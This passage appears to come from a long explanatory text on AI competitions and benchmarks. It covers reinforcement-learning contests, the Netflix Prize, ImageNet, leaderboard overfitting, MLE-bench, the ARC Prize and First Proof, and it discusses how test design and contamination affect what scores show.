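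A method can reasonably be specialised, so one designed for flying helicopters need not play Tetris. Whiteson and colleagues call it "fitting" when a designer adapts a method to the whole range of environments it is meant for. This adaptation becomes overfitting only if it improves the method's test results but makes it worse across that range. In a generalised domain, the organisers have to state the range, or at least draw environments from it.

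They also compare two ways to run such a test. In the open version, designers know how the environments are generated and can sample as many as they like. They can use the test for years, but they may adapt their methods to the generator. In the secret version, designers see only a few samples. This makes such adaptation harder, but it requires a trusted referee and is practical only for a single event. The 2008 competition used the secret version, and Tanner's release of the code made the open version possible afterwards.

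Whiteson and colleagues compared three agents on randomised versions of Mountain Car and two other problems to show that the method of testing can change a conclusion. All three agents divided the range of each measurement into tiles and learned a value for each tile. The "cheater" was given the correct range for every environment. The baseline used one range wide enough for all of them, which made its tiles too coarse. The adaptive agent started without a range and widened it whenever a measurement fell outside it.

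Whiteson and colleagues tried 3,024 settings of each kind of agent on 25 environments and tested the best setting of each on 100 others. The adaptive agent roughly matched the cheater and clearly beat the baseline. With only one environment, a designer could have found the correct range by experimenting and hard-coded it, so adaptation would have brought no advantage. They admit that they chose environments to favour the adaptive agent, so the experiment shows only that a generalised test can detect this kind of ability.

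The competition's results are better evidence, and they support most of the argument made by Whiteson and colleagues. Controllers evolved for one wind condition in 2008 did far worse in the others, and choosing among ten of them became dangerous once the wind could vary within a flight. But the generalised domains did less to reward learning during the test. Whiteson and colleagues had written that strong performance would require substantial learning, but the helicopter winner needed only ten trial flights. The range of conditions was narrow enough that a team could prepare for most of it.

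The 2009 helicopter result also depended on how the organisers combined the runs. An average favours agents that avoid disasters, which makes sense for helicopters. If the organisers had counted how often each entry had the best score, the entry that led in 19 of 20 runs would have won. For tests that mix unrelated tasks, Whiteson and colleagues suggest comparing agents by how often one beats the other, because points in Tetris and points in Mountain Car have no common unit.

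### Atari games as a test suite

In 2013 researchers at the University of Alberta released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets agents play dozens of games for the 1977 Atari 2600 console. It is a benchmark without a fixed competition. Commercial designers had made the games for people, so the tasks were not invented to suit researchers' methods. To further limit environment overfitting, the Alberta group tuned its agents on five games and tested them on the rest.

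DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) made the benchmark famous in 2015 with DQN, a neural network that learned from screen pixels and the score. DQN used the same design and settings for 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score in all 57 games of a larger set, which largely saturated that measure.

These agents were general only in the sense that one learning method could handle many games. Researchers trained a new network for each game and usually tested it on the same game. Agent57 needed up to 78 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play, to pass the human score in a single game. The original emulator also had no randomness, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Researchers later made the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action, but experiments in other environments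 showed that adding randomness does not always prevent or even reveal overfitting.

When researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly in a version of Breakout, a trained agent's score collapsed. In other experiments, agents with perfect training scores could perform very differently from one another on new versions of the same task, and more varied training often helped.

Later competitions therefore went back to hidden variants. In 2018 OpenAI let teams train agents on levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games, then tested the agents on new levels, where they could keep learning. Two of the top three teams started with a network they had already trained, while the other trained from scratch on each test level, according to OpenAI's *Retro contest results*. The agent trained from scratch began with much lower scores but caught up enough to take second place.

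The 2020 Procgen competition used games with program-generated levels, so agents could not simply memorise them. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, announced that the second-round leaderboard would be based on four public games and one private game. It also promised to train each of the top ten entries three times and average the results, since the same method can do well or badly by chance.

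### MineRL

The task in MineRL, first held in 2019, was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. An agent had to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and then get iron for a third that could dig diamonds. It earned points for each new item, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for a diamond, up to a total of 1,571.

The organisers tried to stop teams from winning through sheer computing power or by hard-coding the solution. Teams submitted their learning code, and the organisers retrained the agents from scratch, with a limit of 8 million steps in the game and four days on one machine. The organisers also provided about 60 million recorded steps of human play, so agents did not have to discover everything by trial and error.

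No agent found a diamond in 2019, and the winner averaged about 62 points. In 2020 the organisers also disguised the agent's inventory and actions as unlabelled lists of numbers, so designers could no longer easily write a rule such as "if you have a log, make planks". The winning score fell to about 40. The disguise may not explain the whole drop, since the entrants had changed too.

The 2021 event came close to comparing learning directly with hand-crafting. Its research track kept the restrictions, and the winner there averaged about 77 points. A new track allowed any method, including hand-written steps, and entrants in that track found diamonds. As in Tetris, teams that could put their own knowledge into the program got further than teams that had to make it learn.

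Learning methods later succeeded with more data. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, and after further training with reinforcement learning it could make a diamond pickaxe. Google DeepMind's Dreamer learned to find diamonds without any human examples, using the same settings as it did for more than 150 other tasks. Its agents trained for up to 100 million steps, 12.5 times MineRL's limit, so it did not meet the competition's test of efficiency.

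### Neural MMO

Other players can make an environment unpredictable too. In Neural MMO, many agents share a large map, where they look for food and water, trade, and fight. An agent that does well against one set of opponents may fail against another.

The 2022 competition at IJCAI, an AI conference, drew more than 1,600 submissions. Teams of agents had to complete several goals against opponents they had not met in training. The best entries mostly combined standard reinforcement learning with game-specific engineering.

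In 2023 the organisers varied the tasks and maps as well as the opponents, and tested agents on combinations absent from training. The winner scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline after eight hours of training on a single graphics card. This is good evidence that an agent can generalise within Neural MMO, but the factor of four is harder to interpret because it depends on how good the baseline was.

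### General game-playing agents in 2026

Like DQN, Dreamer can learn many games with the same method but needs separate training for each. Agents built on large pre-trained models can start a new game with far less preparation. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in three-dimensional games. It takes the screen image as input, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can carry out tasks in some games it was not trained on.

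Language models have also finished long commercial games. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, with help from software that an independent engineer wrote to give it information such as a map of where it could walk. Its training data also included a great deal about Pokémon. As with the Tetris result of 2008, much of the knowledge therefore came from people.

Such agents can handle a wider range of games than anything entered in the polyathlon, but a well-known game is a weak test of how quickly they learn. The ARC Prize's interactive tasks test learning speed more directly, with new games that come without instructions.

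## Prediction contests with a hidden test set: the Netflix Prize and ImageNet

In the reinforcement learning competitions, the organisers had to run every agent in a simulator. A prediction contest is much easier to stage because entrants usually submit only a list of answers. The organisers publish the correct answers, called labels, for the training data and withhold them for the test data, as in the common task method, but anyone with an internet connection can enter.

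Most organisers also divide the test data in two. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each team's score on one part. The score on the other part stays secret until the deadline and decides the final ranking. Kaggle, a website that has hosted such contests since 2010, shuffles the two parts together. Teams therefore predict the whole test set without knowing which items belong to which part (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*).

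### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. According to *Recommender Systems* (2012), the company released about 100 million anonymous ratings, from one to five stars, and withheld about 2.8 million more. It published teams' scores on half of the withheld ratings, the "quiz" set, and used the other half, the "test" set, to decide the prize. Teams could upload predictions once a day, as a participant recalls in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*.

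Netflix scored the predictions by root mean squared error (RMSE). Suppose a program predicts three ratings:

| Film | True rating | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The mean of the squared errors is 2.25/3 = 0.75, and the square root of that is about 0.87. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of two stars adds as much to the sum as four errors of one star.

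According to *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (2009), Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test set, and the target was about 0.857. Netflix was therefore offering $1 million to reduce a typical error by about a tenth of a star.

Teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, but the remaining 1.5 points took another 15 months. One of the best single methods was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. One number might roughly represent how comic a film is, and the matching number for a customer how much that person likes comedies. The program predicts a rating by multiplying each pair of matching numbers and adding up the results. According to *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), the most sophisticated version reached an RMSE of 0.8762, which is about 8% better than Cinematch.

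To get further, teams blended many models. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports that the team BellKor combined 107 methods to win the 2007 progress prize, an interim award of $50,000, and that the final winner used at least 800 models. Blending works because models make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel when a team averages the predictions. Suppose every model has an RMSE of 0.90 and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The average of n models then has an RMSE of 0.90 × √(0.9 + 0.1/n), which is 0.877 for two models, 0.859 for ten and 0.854 for a hundred. The last ninety models add very little, but in a contest with a fixed target, that small gain can decide whether a team wins the $1 million prize.

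An alliance called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the target on 26 June 2009 with a 10.05% improvement on the quiz set, according to the team's announcement in MetaFilter's *Cinematch++* (2009). This gave all teams 30 days to submit their final predictions. Many rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble, which finished slightly ahead on the public leaderboard. On the test set, both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567 when rounded to four decimal places, as the rules required. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its predictions 20 minutes earlier.

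Netflix never put the full winning entry into service. Its engineers said in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of building it into their systems. They did use two methods from the 2007 blend, one of them matrix factorisation, after adapting them to handle billions of ratings. By 2012 many customers were also streaming films. Netflix could see what they watched and whether they finished it, so predicting star ratings had become less important. The contest had a problem of construct validity, because RMSE measured how well a program predicted ratings, while Netflix needed to decide which films to recommend.

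The contest did produce knowledge that researchers could use elsewhere. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* found that the best methods from the Netflix Prize were also the best on another large set of film ratings. But researchers also showed that they could identify some of the anonymous customers by comparing the contest data with public film reviews. A customer sued, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

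### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted into about 22,000 categories. An annual contest used it from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. In the main task, teams trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 of the categories. The program then had to name the object in each of about 100,000 new photographs, whose labels the organisers withheld.

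Each photograph had only one official label, although many showed several objects. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a program whose only guess was "apple" would be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph. The top-five error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. In the early years the organisers also scored programs on a single guess, and the ranking was the same.

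| Year | Winner | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, now known as AlexNet. It learned directly from the pixels, while its rivals relied on image features that people had designed. AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. The runner-up's error of 26.2% was slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner. Luck cannot explain such a margin on 100,000 photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's.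 The result changed the field, and most entrants used similar networks the next year.

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the benchmark had largely served its purpose once the winning error reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers retired the classification task.

ResNet's result in 2015 led to claims that computers had surpassed people at recognising images. The human top-five error of 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100, had an error of 12.0%. Many of the first person's mistakes came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or not realising that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet missed small or thin objects more often than the person did, and had more trouble with photographs altered by filters. The comparison therefore depended partly on how well a person had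 memorised 1,000 category names, and was weak evidence about recognising objects in general.

### The 2015 breach

Researchers could also have new systems scored on the ImageNet test set between the annual contests, but only twice a week. In early 2015 several companies were competing to get below the human error of 5.1%. Microsoft's researchers reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). A team at the Chinese company Baidu then claimed a record of 4.58% in *Deep Image* (2015).

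In June the organisers announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, about four times the limit. They asked the team not to submit anything for a year, and Baidu apologised.

It is hard to tell how much the extra submissions helped. If 200 systems had the same true error and made independent mistakes, the luckiest would have a measured error about 0.2 percentage points below its true error on a test of this size. Baidu's systems were probably much alike, so choosing the best of them would have gained less, compared with a lead over Microsoft of 0.36 points. But a team can also use the scores to decide how to change its system, which may gain more than picking a lucky one.

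### How a leaderboard gives away answers

Suppose a public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. If a team changes one answer and its score rises by 1/4,000, the team has learned the correct answer to that question.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much faster attack:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of these lists give, and submit the result.

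On 4,000 questions, random answer lists that score above 50% average about 50.6%. By a rough calculation, 200 random lists are enough to produce a final entry that scores about 55%, without anyone reading the questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public score. That score improved steadily, but the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

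Ordinary tuning can cause a milder version of the same effect. In a Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

A separate final test set protects the prize from this, but the public leaderboard can still be misleading during the contest. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Blum and Hardt found that rounding to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, gave almost no protection against their attack. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best error so far is 20% and the margin is one percentage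 point. An entry with an error of 19.5% leaves the displayed score at 20%, so the team can't tell whether its change helped slightly or did harm. An error of 18.2% changes the displayed score to 18%, rounded to the nearest point.

The Ladder greatly limits what a team can learn from repeated submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible distortion grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many can make it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's guaranteed limit on the distortion rises by less than a quarter when submissions go from 200 to 20,000. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, so it would have done little harm there, although that contest had shown little overfitting.

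The Ladder still needs a fairly large test set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the set is small. The Ladder also works less well if one team holds many accounts, as Baidu's did. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

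### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had spent years tuning systems on the same ImageNet photographs, so overfitting seemed likely. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They copied the method used to build ImageNet's validation set, which had published labels and which most researchers had used for testing. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same period, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each category. Then they ran existing models on the new set, allowing one guess per photograph.

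| Model | Accuracy on old set | Accuracy on new set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on new images collected by following the original dataset's procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for widely used models, but their ranking barely changed. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

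The pattern does not look like overfitting. Researchers had more opportunity to fit newer models to the old photographs, so if overfitting were the cause, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 × (old accuracy) − 20.2, so a model that scored 70% on the old set would lose about 12.5 points and score 57.5% on the new one, while a model that scored 80% would lose about 11.4 points and score 68.6%.

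Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They measured how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its category, and built two more test sets from photographs with higher agreement. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set than on the original, with average agreement of 73%. It was 3.2 points lower on the set with 85% agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set with 93%. All three new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, so a seemingly minor choice in building a test can change accuracy more than years of improvements to models.

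The cause of the drop remains partly disputed. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues argued that matching photographs on noisy estimates of agreement had made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this, they estimated the unexplained drop at about 3.6 points. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

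### Overfitting across 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle's format avoids having to match a new test set to an old one, because the public and private parts normally come from the same random split. If a team has overfitted to the public part, its private score should be worse than its public score. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

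They analysed the 34 contests scored by accuracy most closely. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either was about as likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them had a split that was not properly random, and the other four had little test data. One of those four had only 90 items in its public part, and another used brain recordings from seven people.

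Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions in each contest. In the four contests with the most submissions, one of which had more than 35,000, the largest systematic gap was about one point. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but note that this needs wider study.

One possible explanation, which Blum and Hardt had offered, is that teams in effect apply the Ladder to themselves by taking a public score seriously only when it clearly beats their previous best. Another is that teams use similar methods, which limits how many genuinely different attempts they make.

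### A valid ranking and a valid score

The ImageNet study found that the models' ranking was more reliable than their scores. Someone choosing a classifier in 2019 could have relied on the ranking, but PNASNet would have been right less than 83% of the time on similar photographs.

On Kaggle, by contrast, scores can be accurate while the ranking is largely luck. Suppose a hundred teams have true accuracies between 90.0% and 90.2%. A test of 10,000 items will usually measure each accuracy to within 0.6 points, but that error is larger than the differences between the teams. Roelofs and colleagues point out that teams can therefore move many places between the public and final rankings without any overfitting. In the photo quality contest, Blum and Hardt compared the top ten public submissions on the private data. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they found that only two of the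 other nine differed significantly from the leader.

The ranking of systems will therefore usually stay the same on new data if the gaps between them are larger than the noise and the new data are harder for all of them by a similar amount. Their scores will stay the same only if the new data are as hard as the test set.

### Old contests as a test for AI agents

AI agents can now enter such contests, writing the code and training the models without human help. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 finished Kaggle contests into a benchmark of how well they do this. The OpenAI team chose the contests by hand from 586 candidates and sorted them by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. The engineer would need under two hours for 22 of the tasks, two to ten hours for 38, and longer for 15.

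An agent receives the contest's description and data, and in the standard setup has 24 hours and one graphics processor. It can check whether its file of predictions is in a valid format, but it does not see a score, so it cannot tune itself to a leaderboard. The benchmark then compares its result with the final human leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
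|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a contest with 1,500 teams, an agent would need to place in the top 150 for bronze and the top 13 for gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

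In 2024 the best agent combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, software that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution. The agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each contest, it would have won at least one medal in 34.1% of the contests. Medals won by agents and people are not quite comparable, because agents can use methods invented after the contest ended, but the human entrants often had weeks or months to compete.

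Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the results published in 2026 are hard to compare. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven contests, a rate of 85.71%. All seven came from the 22 contests in the easiest group, and the agent attempted each once. With so few tasks, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 contests, but its developers do not compare their results with the public leaderboard, because the entries there ran under different conditions and averaged several runs.

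Public solutions are a more basic problem. Winners often explain their methods on Kaggle's forums and publish their code, and a language model may have been trained on both. Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a contest, so in those cases Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the published training data, which means the model may have been trained on the answers too. In early experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of data from a well-known Kaggle contest about the *Titanic*.

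Chan and colleagues forbade agents to look up solutions online or submit answers from memory. They also disqualified code that was more than 60% similar to any of the leading public solutions. To look for subtler effects of memorisation, they measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest's web pages and found no link with its performance. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% before.

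This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on remembered solutions, but it does not apply to the models of 2026. They may have learned more from the same pages, and some may have been trained on discussions of MLE-bench itself. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new Kaggle contests, but that would help only until the solutions to those contests also appeared in training data.

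## The ARC Prize and First Proof: contests built on unseen problems

Any published test, such as the old Kaggle contests, may be in a language model's training data along with its solutions. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because most companies do not publish their training data.

The ARC Prize avoids the problem with puzzles that its organisers write for the test and keep off the internet. First Proof uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. MathArena takes problems from new human mathematics contests and gives them to models within days.

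### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, set out the idea behind the ARC Prize in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and the amount of experience it needed. By this definition, a program that plays Go expertly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes.

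To measure this, Chollet wrote the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. In this much smaller invented example, B is a blue cell and R a red one:

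| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B · · | · · · | · B · | · · · | B · B |
| · · · | · · · | · · · | · B · | · · · |
| · · R | B · R | · R · | · R · | R · · |

The first example fits several rules. The blue cell might move down two rows, move to the red cell's row, or drop to the bottom. In the second example it moves down one row and stops above the red cell, which rules out all three. Both examples fit the rule that blue cells fall until something stops them. In the new grid, the blue cell on the left drops one row and rests on the red cell, while the one on the right falls to the bottom.

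Solving the puzzles requires only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one helps little with the next.

### Private puzzles and prize conditions

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has run an annual contest on Kaggle since 2024. Teams practise on public puzzles but are ranked on a fully private set. The foundation keeps a separate "semi-private" set for commercial models, because testing them requires sending the puzzles to a company's servers, where they could leak.

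Contest entries run offline, so no team can call a commercial model. One of the leading entries of 2026, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors in one track and for nine hours on a single, larger processor in the other. Winners must publish their solutions as open source.

The last condition changed who won first prize in 2024. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's technical report. MindsAI, the team that reached 55.5%, did not publish its code, so first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%. Nobody won the $600,000 grand prize, which required 85%.

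### From 20% to 91%

The history of the contests comes mainly from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the 2026 results come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Year | Test | Teams | Best prize-winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 in both tracks | 91.25% |
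| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 in both tracks | 72.56% |

The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entries used test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Language models without such adaptation did badly on ARC-AGI-1 no matter how large they were.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It was ineligible for the prize because it was not open source and could not run offline. In a study by LeGris and colleagues, ordinary people had averaged about 64% on a set of public puzzles.

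The foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles look like the earlier ones but combine several rules, and people take about 300 seconds on each, up from 30. More than 400 people tried them and got about 60% right on average, while the public version of OpenAI's o3 got about 3%.

By the end of 2025, the score depended heavily on how much a developer spent per puzzle. The contest winner, a team from NVIDIA, reached 24% at ARC Prize's limit of $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle. It also reports 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle, or 150 times the contest's limit.

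A year later Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% within the contest's limits, and three other teams also passed 85%. Better open-source language models probably account for much of the gain. Frieder's entry used one with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware, while NVIDIA's team had used one with 4 billion. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step compared and revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices. No unchanged entry from 2025 ran again in 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the teams.

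### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win, usually over six or more levels.

The foundation published only 25 of the games. It holds back 55 more to test commercial models and another 55 for the contest, and it deliberately made these unlike the public ones. Its developers judged two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

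The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, the foundation divides the moves of a fairly good human player by the agent's and squares the result:

- A person needs 10 moves and the agent 20: (10/20)² = 25%.
- A person needs 10 moves and the agent 100: (10/100)² = 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. One that completes all five but always needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, so a modest score can come from an agent that solves every game slowly.

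The earliest scores were too low for that explanation. The foundation stops an agent after about five times the human number of moves, and a level completed at that limit still scores roughly 4%. The best model in March scored 0.5% overall, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting each by its weight in the score.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and accepted the game if at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold. The human move count comes only from people who completed the level. A typical person who played all the games would therefore score well below 100%.

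### Six months from 0.5% to 99.9%

The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores for leading commercial models. In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

| Date, 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
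| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state. The run in the standard setup cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game, and the run with the adapter cost about $19,000.

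Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, using far less computing than this. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### The dispute over high scores

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. OpenAI blamed the setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and that turning on two settings available to any customer tripled the score.

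The foundation had good reason to distrust added software. Researchers at Duke University wrote a program to guide a model through the games after studying three of them. The program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the improvement evidently came from what the researchers knew about particular games. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with NVIDIA's agent software, up from 30%, but only the public games were used. The foundation has published a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human players' moves.

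OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. It is also odd to test an agent that forgets its reasoning after each move if people will use it with its memory on. The adapter results are therefore probably the better measure of what these models can do, but they make it harder to compare companies because each company supplies its own adapter.

A more serious concern is that developers can train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes that they weakened the first two tests this way, perhaps unintentionally. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, even a private puzzle will resemble something the model has practised.

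As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not how much that raised the score, since the public puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online.

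Nobody outside the companies knows how much their newest models practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Such practice should help less on the private games, which are unlike the public ones. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the best models can work out small, unfamiliar games for themselves. They are weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because the score counts moves within a game and does not account for a model's prior experience, which is far greater than a person's.

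With ARC-AGI-2 nearly saturated, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### First Proof

Research mathematics demands new ideas, but it is hard to turn into a fair test. Nobody knows whether an open problem has a solution or how hard it would be to find, and the proof of a solved problem is usually online. In 2026 a group of mathematicians avoided both difficulties with First Proof, a project that collected problems that had come up in their colleagues' research and whose proofs were finished but unpublished.

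Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, compare its two rounds of ten problems each:

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Who could enter | Anyone | Systems built only on public models |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours |
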